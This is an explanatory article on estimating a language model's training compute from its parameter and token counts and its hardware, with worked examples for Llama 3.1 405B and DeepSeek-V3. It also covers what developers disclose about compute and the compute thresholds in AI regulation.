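# Estimating an AI model's training compute from its architecture, training tokens and serving behaviour

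## What training compute is and why it has to be estimated

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Most public estimates for the leading language models of the past two years are between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Researchers use it as a rough guide to a model's capability, since models trained with more compute have tended to do better on tests. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written training compute into statutes.

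Developers seldom publish their models' training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells models to businesses, stated how much compute the final training run of their flagship model used. For the other eleven, anyone who wants the number has to estimate it from public information about the model's size, the amount of training text, the chips and the training time. If that information is missing, they have to use the speed, price and answers of the service the developer sells.

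### Terms

FLOP are floating point operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Working out 3 × 4 + 5 takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years, which implies the laptop does about 10¹² FLOP/s. Chips can perform a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as one operation. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of such figures, counts the pair as two, as chip makers usually do in their specifications, so mixing the conventions puts an estimate off by a factor of 2.

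A parameter is a number in a model that training adjusts. A formula that predicts a flat's rent as *a* times the floor area plus *b* times the number of rooms has two parameters, *a* and *b*; a large language model has billions. A token is a word or part of one, and a 100,000-word English novel is roughly 130,000 tokens long. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and ten trillion tokens would fill about 75 million such novels. In the formulas, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training, counting repeats.

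Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next token at each position. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the error, so that it can adjust them all slightly. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass about four, so training compute is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a single novel of 130,000 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 130,000, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The laptop above would need thirteen minutes to do this if it could run at full speed throughout.

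A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called experts. Its total parameters are those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. A model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters fills as much memory as a dense model of 100 billion, but needs only as much compute per training token as a dense model of 10 billion. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets the rules for the organisation's database, therefore counts only the active experts. In this example, using the total in the formula would overstate the compute tenfold.

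Pretraining is the first long run, in which the model learns from a large body of text to continue any passage. After "the kettle is on the", for example, it should learn to favour "stove". Post-training then tunes the model on example answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the better attempts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an existing model, V3.

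Serving a finished model to users also has two phases. If someone pastes in a letter of 2,000 tokens and asks for a summary, the server first processes the whole letter at once, which is called prefill, and then produces the summary one token at a time, which is called decode. Neither phase is part of training compute, but decode is useful to an estimator because any customer can observe its speed and price, which depend partly on the number of active parameters.

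### Final run, research compute and dollars

Strictly, a model's training compute is the FLOP used in its final run, meaning the pretraining and post-training that produced the released version. A company's research compute also includes earlier experiments, abandoned runs, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that are never released. News reports and policy arguments often confuse the two. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them at OpenAI and at the smaller Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, matching each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

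The inputs are not precise enough to justify the decimals. MiniMax and Z.ai stated their spending in stock-market filings, but OpenAI's 2024 total of about $5 billion is based on documents it showed investors that September, when the last quarter was still a projection. To reach that total, Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI spread its research compute expense over two years. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's final-run share drops to 12.2%. Even so, the final runs would have to cost more than twice as much as estimated to make up most of any of the three budgets.

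The pattern does not always hold. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its small model Granite 3 8B cost about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer, by contrast, spent $6 million of its $7–8 million on compute and about $1.5 million on research and development.

Compute for the final training run can also fall while compute for research rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

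A figure in dollars depends on chip prices, and on how well the developer used the chips, as much as on the number of operations:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model needs. For pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With a utilisation of 0.25 and a price of $2, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The same run costs $12 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $56 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price.

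For the same reason, a share of spending can't be read as a share of FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

A company's total compute spending covers serving customers as well as research, so nobody can work out one model's training FLOP from it. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving customers in 2024, on top of the $5 billion for research, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

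### What developers disclose and what they hide

How much an outsider has to infer depends mainly on how the developer released the model. If the developer publishes the weights (the file of trained parameters), anyone can count the parameters, even without a report, but the weights do not reveal how many tokens were used in training. A developer that offers only an API, a paid connection through which customers send prompts to its servers, need not disclose either number.

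| Release | Example | What outsiders know | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with a technical report | DeepSeek-R1 | Architecture, parameters, size of the training data, chips, training time | Little for the final run; most of the research compute |
| Open weights without a token count | AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6 | Architecture, parameters | Training tokens, and with them the FLOP |
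| API only | OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 | Speed, price, answers, test scores | Parameters, tokens and FLOP |

These categories have exceptions. Writer offers its flagship model only through an API but still discloses its compute and the size of its data. Companies can also stop disclosing. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the 2024 edition of the transparency index and none for the 2025 edition. Across all the topics that Wan and colleagues score, the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 41 between the two editions, although the indicators and the set of companies also changed.

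Developers disclose the least about the models that probably used the most training compute. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Its report counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which 45 were released through an API.

Anthropic made a partial exception on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models, and that most of those released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them far less. McCandlish conceded that publishing this had a competitive downside, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The statement doesn't give an exact figure for any model, but its upper limit for most of them is enough to rule out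 some existing estimates.

### Who makes the estimates, and for what

Much of the public discussion of training compute relies on one source, Epoch AI's database of notable models. Stanford HAI uses it for its charts of training compute, and legal commentators repeat Epoch AI's projections of how many models will exceed a given compute threshold. An error in a single entry can therefore spread widely. The database is also incomplete. For 2023, it held 70 notable base models but had compute figures for only 44, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

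Regulators use training compute to decide which models the strictest rules cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois have adopted the same threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and has its own rules on which operations count. A developer knows whether its model exceeds these thresholds, but a journalist, competitor or official who doubts the developer's word has to rely on an estimate.

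The choice of threshold also depends on such estimates. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP as a burden on smaller developers and put leading models at roughly 10²⁷. McCandlish's statement came four days later. Both claims can be true, since Sacks was describing leading models in general and McCandlish was describing most of one company's models. But McCandlish included some of the Claude models that had advanced the frontier, and for those 10²⁷ would be more than ten times too high. McCandlish drew the opposite conclusion about the law, saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

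Industry analysts ask whether a laboratory's results fit its resources. Training compute had grown roughly 100-fold with each earlier GPT release, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for customers and experiments. A claim that GPT-5 used that much pretraining compute would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hardware.

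The same reasoning applies to a small laboratory that seems to keep pace with a rich one. It may have used more compute than outsiders think, or needed fewer experiments because it learned from the leaders, for example through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If followers can skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI is sceptical that copying lets such firms keep up, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

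### The order of work

An estimator first looks for the model's architecture and the number of training tokens. These are used to count the operations in training, usually as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Epoch AI prefers the first method because the second normally requires a guess at the utilisation. The hardware calculation is still a good check when the developer has disclosed its chips and training time. If the two results are far apart, one of the inputs is wrong or the developer has left out a stage of training. If the hardware details are public but the token count is not, the estimate has to rely on the hardware calculation alone.

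Developers of models served through an API usually don't publish the inputs to either route, so the estimator has to infer them. Active parameters can be inferred from the speed and price of the service, total parameters from how many obscure facts the model has memorised, and training tokens from what comparable developers have used. A cruder fallback is to compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Each inferred quantity adds error to the estimate, so the range has to widen as the estimate relies less on published figures. In Epoch AI's database, the 90% interval extends a factor of 3 above and below the estimate when the developer reports the inputs, and a factor of about 31 for a case such as GPT-4, whose entry relies on second-hand reports of the chips and training time.

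## Counting operations from parameters and tokens

The 6ND rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Errors are larger for long documents and very small models, and largest for mixture-of-experts models when the estimator uses the wrong N.

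### Where the factor of 6 comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the model's width is the length of this list. Each layer has two main parts: attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. Almost all the parameters in both parts are in matrices, and the chip's main work is multiplying each token's list of numbers by these matrices.

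A matrix that turns three input numbers into two output numbers has six parameters. For each output, the chip multiplies the three inputs by three parameters and adds the products to a running total. The two outputs therefore take six multiplications and six additions, or two FLOP per parameter. The same ratio holds for matrices of any size, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

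The backward pass computes two results for every parameter. Suppose a parameter of 3 multiplies an input of 4, and the backward pass has already found that the error rises by 0.5 for each unit the output rises. The parameter's effect on the error is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which the training software uses to adjust the parameter. The input's effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which the layer below uses in its own calculation. The chip adds each product to a running total, because one parameter is used for many tokens and one input affects many outputs. Each parameter therefore requires two multiplications and two additions per token, which comes to 4N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

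Together the two passes take 6N FLOP per token, and training on D tokens takes 6ND.

Epoch AI lists two small exceptions. The first layer has no layer below it, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. Training also takes operations to update the parameters, but only once per batch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly with batches of 16 million tokens, so even a hundred operations per parameter at each update would add less than 0.00001 FLOP per parameter per token.

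The derivation also covers training in which the developer keeps some parameters fixed, or frozen, for example when adding image input to a finished language model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, counts four FLOP for a frozen parameter instead of six. Training still has to pass the error back through the parameter, but it doesn't have to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

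Some estimators treat the 6 as uncertain. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the emissions from training thousands of open models, puts the constant between 5 and 8 for most language models, with 6 as the baseline and 7 for encoder-decoder models. Using 5 instead of 6 would lower an estimate by 17%, and using 8 would raise it by 33%. The paper attributes the variation to the balance between attention and feed-forward computation, which an estimator who knows the architecture can calculate.

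### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's flagship model of July 2024 is the simplest large example, since it is dense and Meta published both inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵, but probably used the same rule, since a count that included all of attention would have been higher. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the rule.

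The architecture confirms the parameter count. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. In each layer, attention uses two matrices of 16,384 × 16,384 and two of 16,384 × 1,024, for a total of 0.57 billion parameters. The feed-forward block uses three matrices of 16,384 × 53,248, or 2.62 billion parameters. Together, the 126 layers have 401.6 billion. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the input and output matrices, each 128,000 × 16,384, add 4.2 billion, bringing the total to 405.8 billion. An estimator can do the same calculation for any model whose developer has released a configuration file but no parameter count.

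D needs more care, because reports often contain several token figures. Meta's report also mentions a training corpus of "about 15T" tokens, which would give 3.6 × 10²⁵. If a developer publishes only the number of training steps and the batch size, multiplying them gives D, but the batch size may have changed during the run. Meta planned its learning-rate schedule for 1.2 million steps, which at the final batch size of 16 million tokens gives 19.2 trillion tokens, 23% more than the published 15.6 trillion. But Meta used batches of 8 million tokens for nearly all of the first 2.87 trillion, which took about 359,000 steps. The remaining 841,000 steps at 16 million bring the total to 16.3 trillion, within 5% of the published figure.

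Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, because models of the same size can be trained on very different numbers of tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses 6ND to estimate the compute of several small models. The data company DatologyAI trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

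### Attention and context length

The rule covers only operations that use a parameter. Attention also has operations that combine tokens with one another without using parameters. The number of these operations depends on the context length, which is the number of tokens the model processes as one sequence.

For each earlier token, attention does two things. It compares the current token with the earlier one, which takes a multiplication and an addition for each unit of width, and it then mixes in some of the earlier token's content, which takes the same again. That is 4 FLOP per unit of width for each pair of tokens in each layer. Tripling this to include the backward pass gives the extra FLOP per token:

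12 × layers × width × context length

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds this term to 6N to measure how efficiently chips are used, and credits it to Google's report on its PaLM model. The term is an upper limit because it assumes that every token is compared with every other token in the sequence. In a language model, each token can use only the tokens before it, which on average make up half the sequence. Software that skips comparisons with later tokens halves this work, and the factor falls from 12 to 6.

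Kaplan and colleagues' formula amounts to a factor of 6. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, note that other researchers use 12. The two factors are consistent if the lower one leaves out the skipped pairs, but anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check which factor each paper used.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the term has the following size next to the 2,430 billion FLOP per token that 6N gives.

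| Context length (tokens) | Attention, all pairs (billion FLOP per token) | Share of 6N, all pairs | Share of 6N, forbidden pairs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 101 | 4% | 2% |
| 8,192 | 203 | 8% | 4% |
| 32,768 | 812 | 33% | 17% |
| 131,072 | 3,247 | 134% | 67% |

There is a shortcut for models with the usual proportions, in which a layer has about 12 × width² parameters. With the forbidden pairs skipped, attention adds roughly

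context length ÷ (12 × width)

to the 6ND total. This is why Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term for models whose width was far above a twelfth of the context length. Their standard context was 1,024 tokens, so a width of 1,000 already kept the addition under 9%.

Developers usually train on short sequences for most of the run and lengthen them near the end. Meta's report gives the reason: the cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence length. An estimate should therefore treat each stage separately:

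C ≈ 6ND + 6 × layers × width × (T₁D₁ + T₂D₂ + …)

Here D₁ is the number of tokens the model processed at context length T₁, and so on. Llama 3.1 405B trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Meta then lengthened them in six stages to about 131,000, using about 800 billion tokens. If those 800 billion are part of the 15.6 trillion, and the model processed all of them at the full length, attention adds 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total rises to 4.07 × 10²⁵. The long sequences then account for 46% of the attention term, although they contain only 5% of the tokens.

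Erben and colleagues got almost the same number, 4.06 × 10²⁵, from a more detailed calculation for this model, and they recommend plain 6ND for most purposes because the difference was so small. However, Meta's wording leaves some doubt about whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion from the long-context stage. The report describes that stage as following the training on 15.6 trillion tokens. If the 800 billion are additional, total compute would be about 4.3 × 10²⁵, 13% above the simple figure.

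Attention may also take fewer operations than the context length implies. Developers pack several short documents into one sequence to avoid wasting space, and many then block attention between documents. If a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds four documents of 2,048 tokens each, the average token attends to about 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, and attention takes a quarter as many operations. Meta blocked attention between documents, as did the developer of Beam, a model from November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes only about 2% of pretraining operations to attention. Outsiders rarely know the lengths of the training documents, so a figure they calculate from the context length is best read as a maximum.

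The attention term matters more in small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software written by AI agents, counts every operation in three small models. Attention between tokens accounted for 26.5% of the FLOP in a model with 130 million parameters and 18.8% in one with 500 million, both with sequences of 4,096 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies small models with potentially long contexts, keeps the attention term for the same reason and warns that omitting it causes a systematic error.

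### Embeddings

The two vocabulary matrices need different treatment. The input matrix, or embedding, holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. When the input contains the token for "kettle", the software copies out that token's row, and Epoch AI counts this lookup as zero FLOP. The output matrix requires arithmetic, because to predict the next token the model multiplies its final list of numbers by the whole matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

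N should therefore include the output matrix but not the input matrix, as it does in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Some developers use a single matrix for both, in which case N should include it once.

Whether the parameter count includes the input embeddings hardly matters for a large model. The input embedding matrix of Llama 3.1 405B holds 2.1 billion parameters, about 0.5% of the total. The effect is much larger for the original 2017 transformer, which had 213 million parameters. Epoch AI added up the operations in its layers and obtained 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for 7.5 billion training tokens, while 6ND with all the parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Nearly all of the difference comes from 62 million embedding parameters.

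*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) gives three ways to count N: without either vocabulary matrix, with only the output matrix, and with both. The two matrices make up between 15% and 67% of all parameters in the study's models. At 67%, counting both would overstate the compute by half and counting neither would understate it by half.

Kaplan and colleagues excluded both matrices, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included both, as Pearce and Song (2024) explain in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5, which implies much smaller models trained on more text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* names the omission of embeddings as one of the main causes of this disagreement.

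### Repeated text and repeated calculation

Since D includes repeated tokens, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes the rule as

C ≈ 6 × N × U × (1 + R)

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. If a developer has 2 trillion unique tokens and goes through them four times, R is 3 and D is 8 trillion. An estimator who took the size of the dataset for D would get a quarter of the true compute. Many developers repeat only their best sources, such as mathematics and code, so there may be no single value of R. A statement that a model "trained on" a number of tokens is usually safer to use than a description of the dataset.

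Training software may also repeat calculations to save memory. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so the software can discard them and recompute them when needed. If it recomputes all of them, it runs a second forward pass, and the chips perform about 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N.

Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP, the operations in one forward and one backward pass, from hardware FLOP, which also counts repeated operations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a method that repeats only selected parts of the calculation. For a model with a trillion parameters, the chips reached 56.3% of their peak speed counting model FLOP and 57.0% counting hardware FLOP, so the repeats added little more than 1% to the number of operations. Meta avoided the repeats on sequences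 of 8,192 tokens.

Estimates of training compute normally refer to model FLOP, which is the quantity 6ND gives. A reported hardware FLOP count can be up to a third higher for the same run.

Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Epoch AI still counts each multiplication as one FLOP, whatever the format. Erben and colleagues suggest that the constant could fall from 6 to 0.16 for an experimental design with 1-bit parameters, but they derive this from the energy each operation consumes. Their figure therefore measures energy use rather than the number of operations, and mixing it with ordinary FLOP counts would make the compute of two similar training runs appear to differ by a factor of almost forty.

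### Counting active parameters

Developers usually state how many active parameters a mixture-of-experts model has. If the published number is rounded or missing, an estimator can calculate it from the configuration file.

In most layers of such a model, the experts take the place of the single feed-forward block. A small matrix called the router scores them for each token and selects those with the highest scores. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. Attention and the output matrix work as they do in a dense model. The count is therefore:

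active parameters = parameters that every token uses + (routed experts per token × parameters per expert × number of expert layers)

DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the model's matrices. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward blocks, and each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. In those 58 layers, each token goes to eight routed experts and the shared one (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, or 44 million parameters in total.

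| Component | Parameters in each (millions) | Number used per token | Active parameters (billions) | Stored parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 187.1 | 61 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks | 396.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Experts | 44.0 | 9 × 58 = 522 | 23.0 | 656.5 |
| Routers | 1.8 | 58 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output matrix | 926.7 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input embedding | 926.7 | lookup only | 0 | 0.9 |
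| Total | | | 36.6 | 671.0 |

Both totals match DeepSeek's figures after rounding. The table also shows that multiplying the total parameter count by the fraction of routed experts used underestimates the active count, because more than a third of the active parameters lie outside the experts and every token uses them. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts, or 1/32, and 671 billion divided by 32 is 21 billion, little more than half the correct number.

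Chips running a mixture-of-experts model have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts, and they often wait while this happens. Wang and colleagues multiply their estimates for these models by 1.5 to allow for routing and communication. That is reasonable for emissions, since chips still draw power while they wait. But an estimate of training compute should leave the 1.5 out, because waiting adds no operations and the router's own calculations involve only 0.3% of V3's active parameters.

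### DeepSeek-V3's operation count

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Qwen3-8B has about a hundredth of V3's total parameters but took roughly half as much training compute, because it has a fifth as many active parameters and trained on more than twice as many tokens.

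Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek put V3's training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token with sequences of 4,096 tokens. This is 13% higher than the rule's estimate of 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, DeepSeek's figure comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Attention can account for the gap, though only if the estimator uses the right dimensions. The formula in the section on context length assumes that the attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, together have the same width as the model. V3's heads are much wider than that. DeepSeek's configuration file specifies 128 heads, each of which compares tokens using 192 numbers and passes on content using 128. For such a model the extra FLOP per token, with the forbidden pairs skipped, are:

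3 × layers × heads × (192 + 128) × context length

At 4,096 tokens this comes to 31 billion. Adding six times the 36.6 billion active parameters from the table gives 250 billion, which matches DeepSeek's figure. The version that uses the model's width gives 11 billion instead of 31 billion, about a third of the correct amount.

The same calculation works for the older DeepSeek-V2, whose heads have the same dimensions. It has 21 billion active parameters and 60 layers, so the estimate is 126 + 30 = 156 billion FLOP per token, and Zhao and colleagues give 155 billion. Their figures for other companies' models are less consistent. They give 394 billion FLOP per token for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, although 6N alone would be 432 billion. For Llama 3.1 405B they give 2,448 billion, less than 1% above 6N. They do not explain how they counted, so their figures for DeepSeek's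 own models deserve more weight than those for other companies' models.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict more than one token ahead. The 37 billion parameters exclude the extra module used for this, and the 250 billion FLOP apparently do too. The module consists of one more layer and a second use of the output matrix. It involves about 1.5 billion parameters per token and adds roughly 4% to the compute, bringing the total to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a module accounts for a larger share of the compute in a small model, taking 18.3% of all operations in the 1-billion-parameter model that *ForgeTrain* examined.

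After the main run, DeepSeek extended V3's context length first to about 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, attention takes several times as much compute as the rest of the model, but this stage used only about 4% of the GPU hours DeepSeek reports.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside source, applies its own formulas to V3 and obtains 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the 6ND estimate. All of these figures, from 2.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁴, lie within about 15% of 6ND. When a model's active parameters and training tokens are published, using the right N and D therefore matters far more than choosing between 6ND and a detailed count.

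## Checking the count against chips and training time

An estimator can also work out training compute from the hardware that performed it:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. The chip's 16-bit peak is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

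2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI published only the chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit format and the utilisation of 0.3, so an error in either would directly affect the result.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for reporting their compute. A developer that changes the number of chips during a run applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

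### Why chips fall short of their peak

Chips run below their peak speed in practice because their arithmetic units spend some of the time waiting for data from memory, for the results of earlier calculations and for other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical utilisation of large training runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%.

DeepSeek's timings for V3 show where some of the capacity goes. The company trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and divided the layers among them, so a chip with later layers had to wait for the chips with earlier ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, this waiting took 2.06 seconds of each 19.9-second training step, or about 10%. The chips also used up to 20 of their 132 processors to move data instead of doing the model's arithmetic. Moving data is a particular problem on the H800, which Nvidia adapted from the H100 to comply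 with export rules. Its links to other chips in the same server carry 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

Even frequent hardware failures can have little effect on utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered it by only about 1%.

### Choosing the right peak and utilisation

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. The H100 and H800 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so assuming the wrong format throws the estimate off by a factor of 2. The error can be larger on older chips. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the format, and Epoch AI estimates that this omission could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4.

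When a run mixes number formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak throughput of the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the compute. For DeepSeek-V3, switching to the 8-bit peak without halving the utilisation would double the estimate.

Nvidia's specifications also list peaks that assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when two of every four parameters are zero. These peaks are twice the ordinary ones, but the feature does not speed up a model trained without such zeros. The H100's 16-bit peak with sparsity is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same as its ordinary 8-bit peak, so the two are easy to confuse.

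The utilisation has to cover the same operations as the estimate. With full recomputation, for example, a utilisation of 48% in hardware FLOP is 36% in model FLOP. Developers also differ in how they count attention. For the same training speed, Zhao and colleagues give V3's utilisation as 43.7% if they count every pair of tokens and 38.9% if they leave out the pairs that a language model can't use.

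Idle time causes another mismatch, because developers often measure utilisation while training is running smoothly, but chip-hours may include interruptions, evaluation and time when chips had no work. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 1.376 million H100 hours for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters. That is almost exactly 56 days on all 1,024 of its chips, so the figure looks like calendar time multiplied by the size of the cluster. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the previous version, says that one post-training stage included about 12 hours of evaluation and checks, and that another, which should have taken 18 hours, lasted several days because the cluster was unstable. Applying a utilisation measured during smooth running to all 1.376 million hours would therefore overstate the compute.

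### DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800 hours for V3's pretraining. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the operation count by this time gives the average speed of each chip:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This is about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, well within the usual range, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used both formats, so neither percentage is exact. The 16-bit figure is better for comparing with other models because most developers train in 16-bit. Zhao and colleagues also use the 16-bit peak.

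DeepSeek's own count of 250 billion FLOP per token, which includes attention, gives an even closer match. It implies an average speed of 386 trillion FLOP/s, or 39% of the 16-bit peak, compared with the 385 trillion FLOP/s and 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues report.

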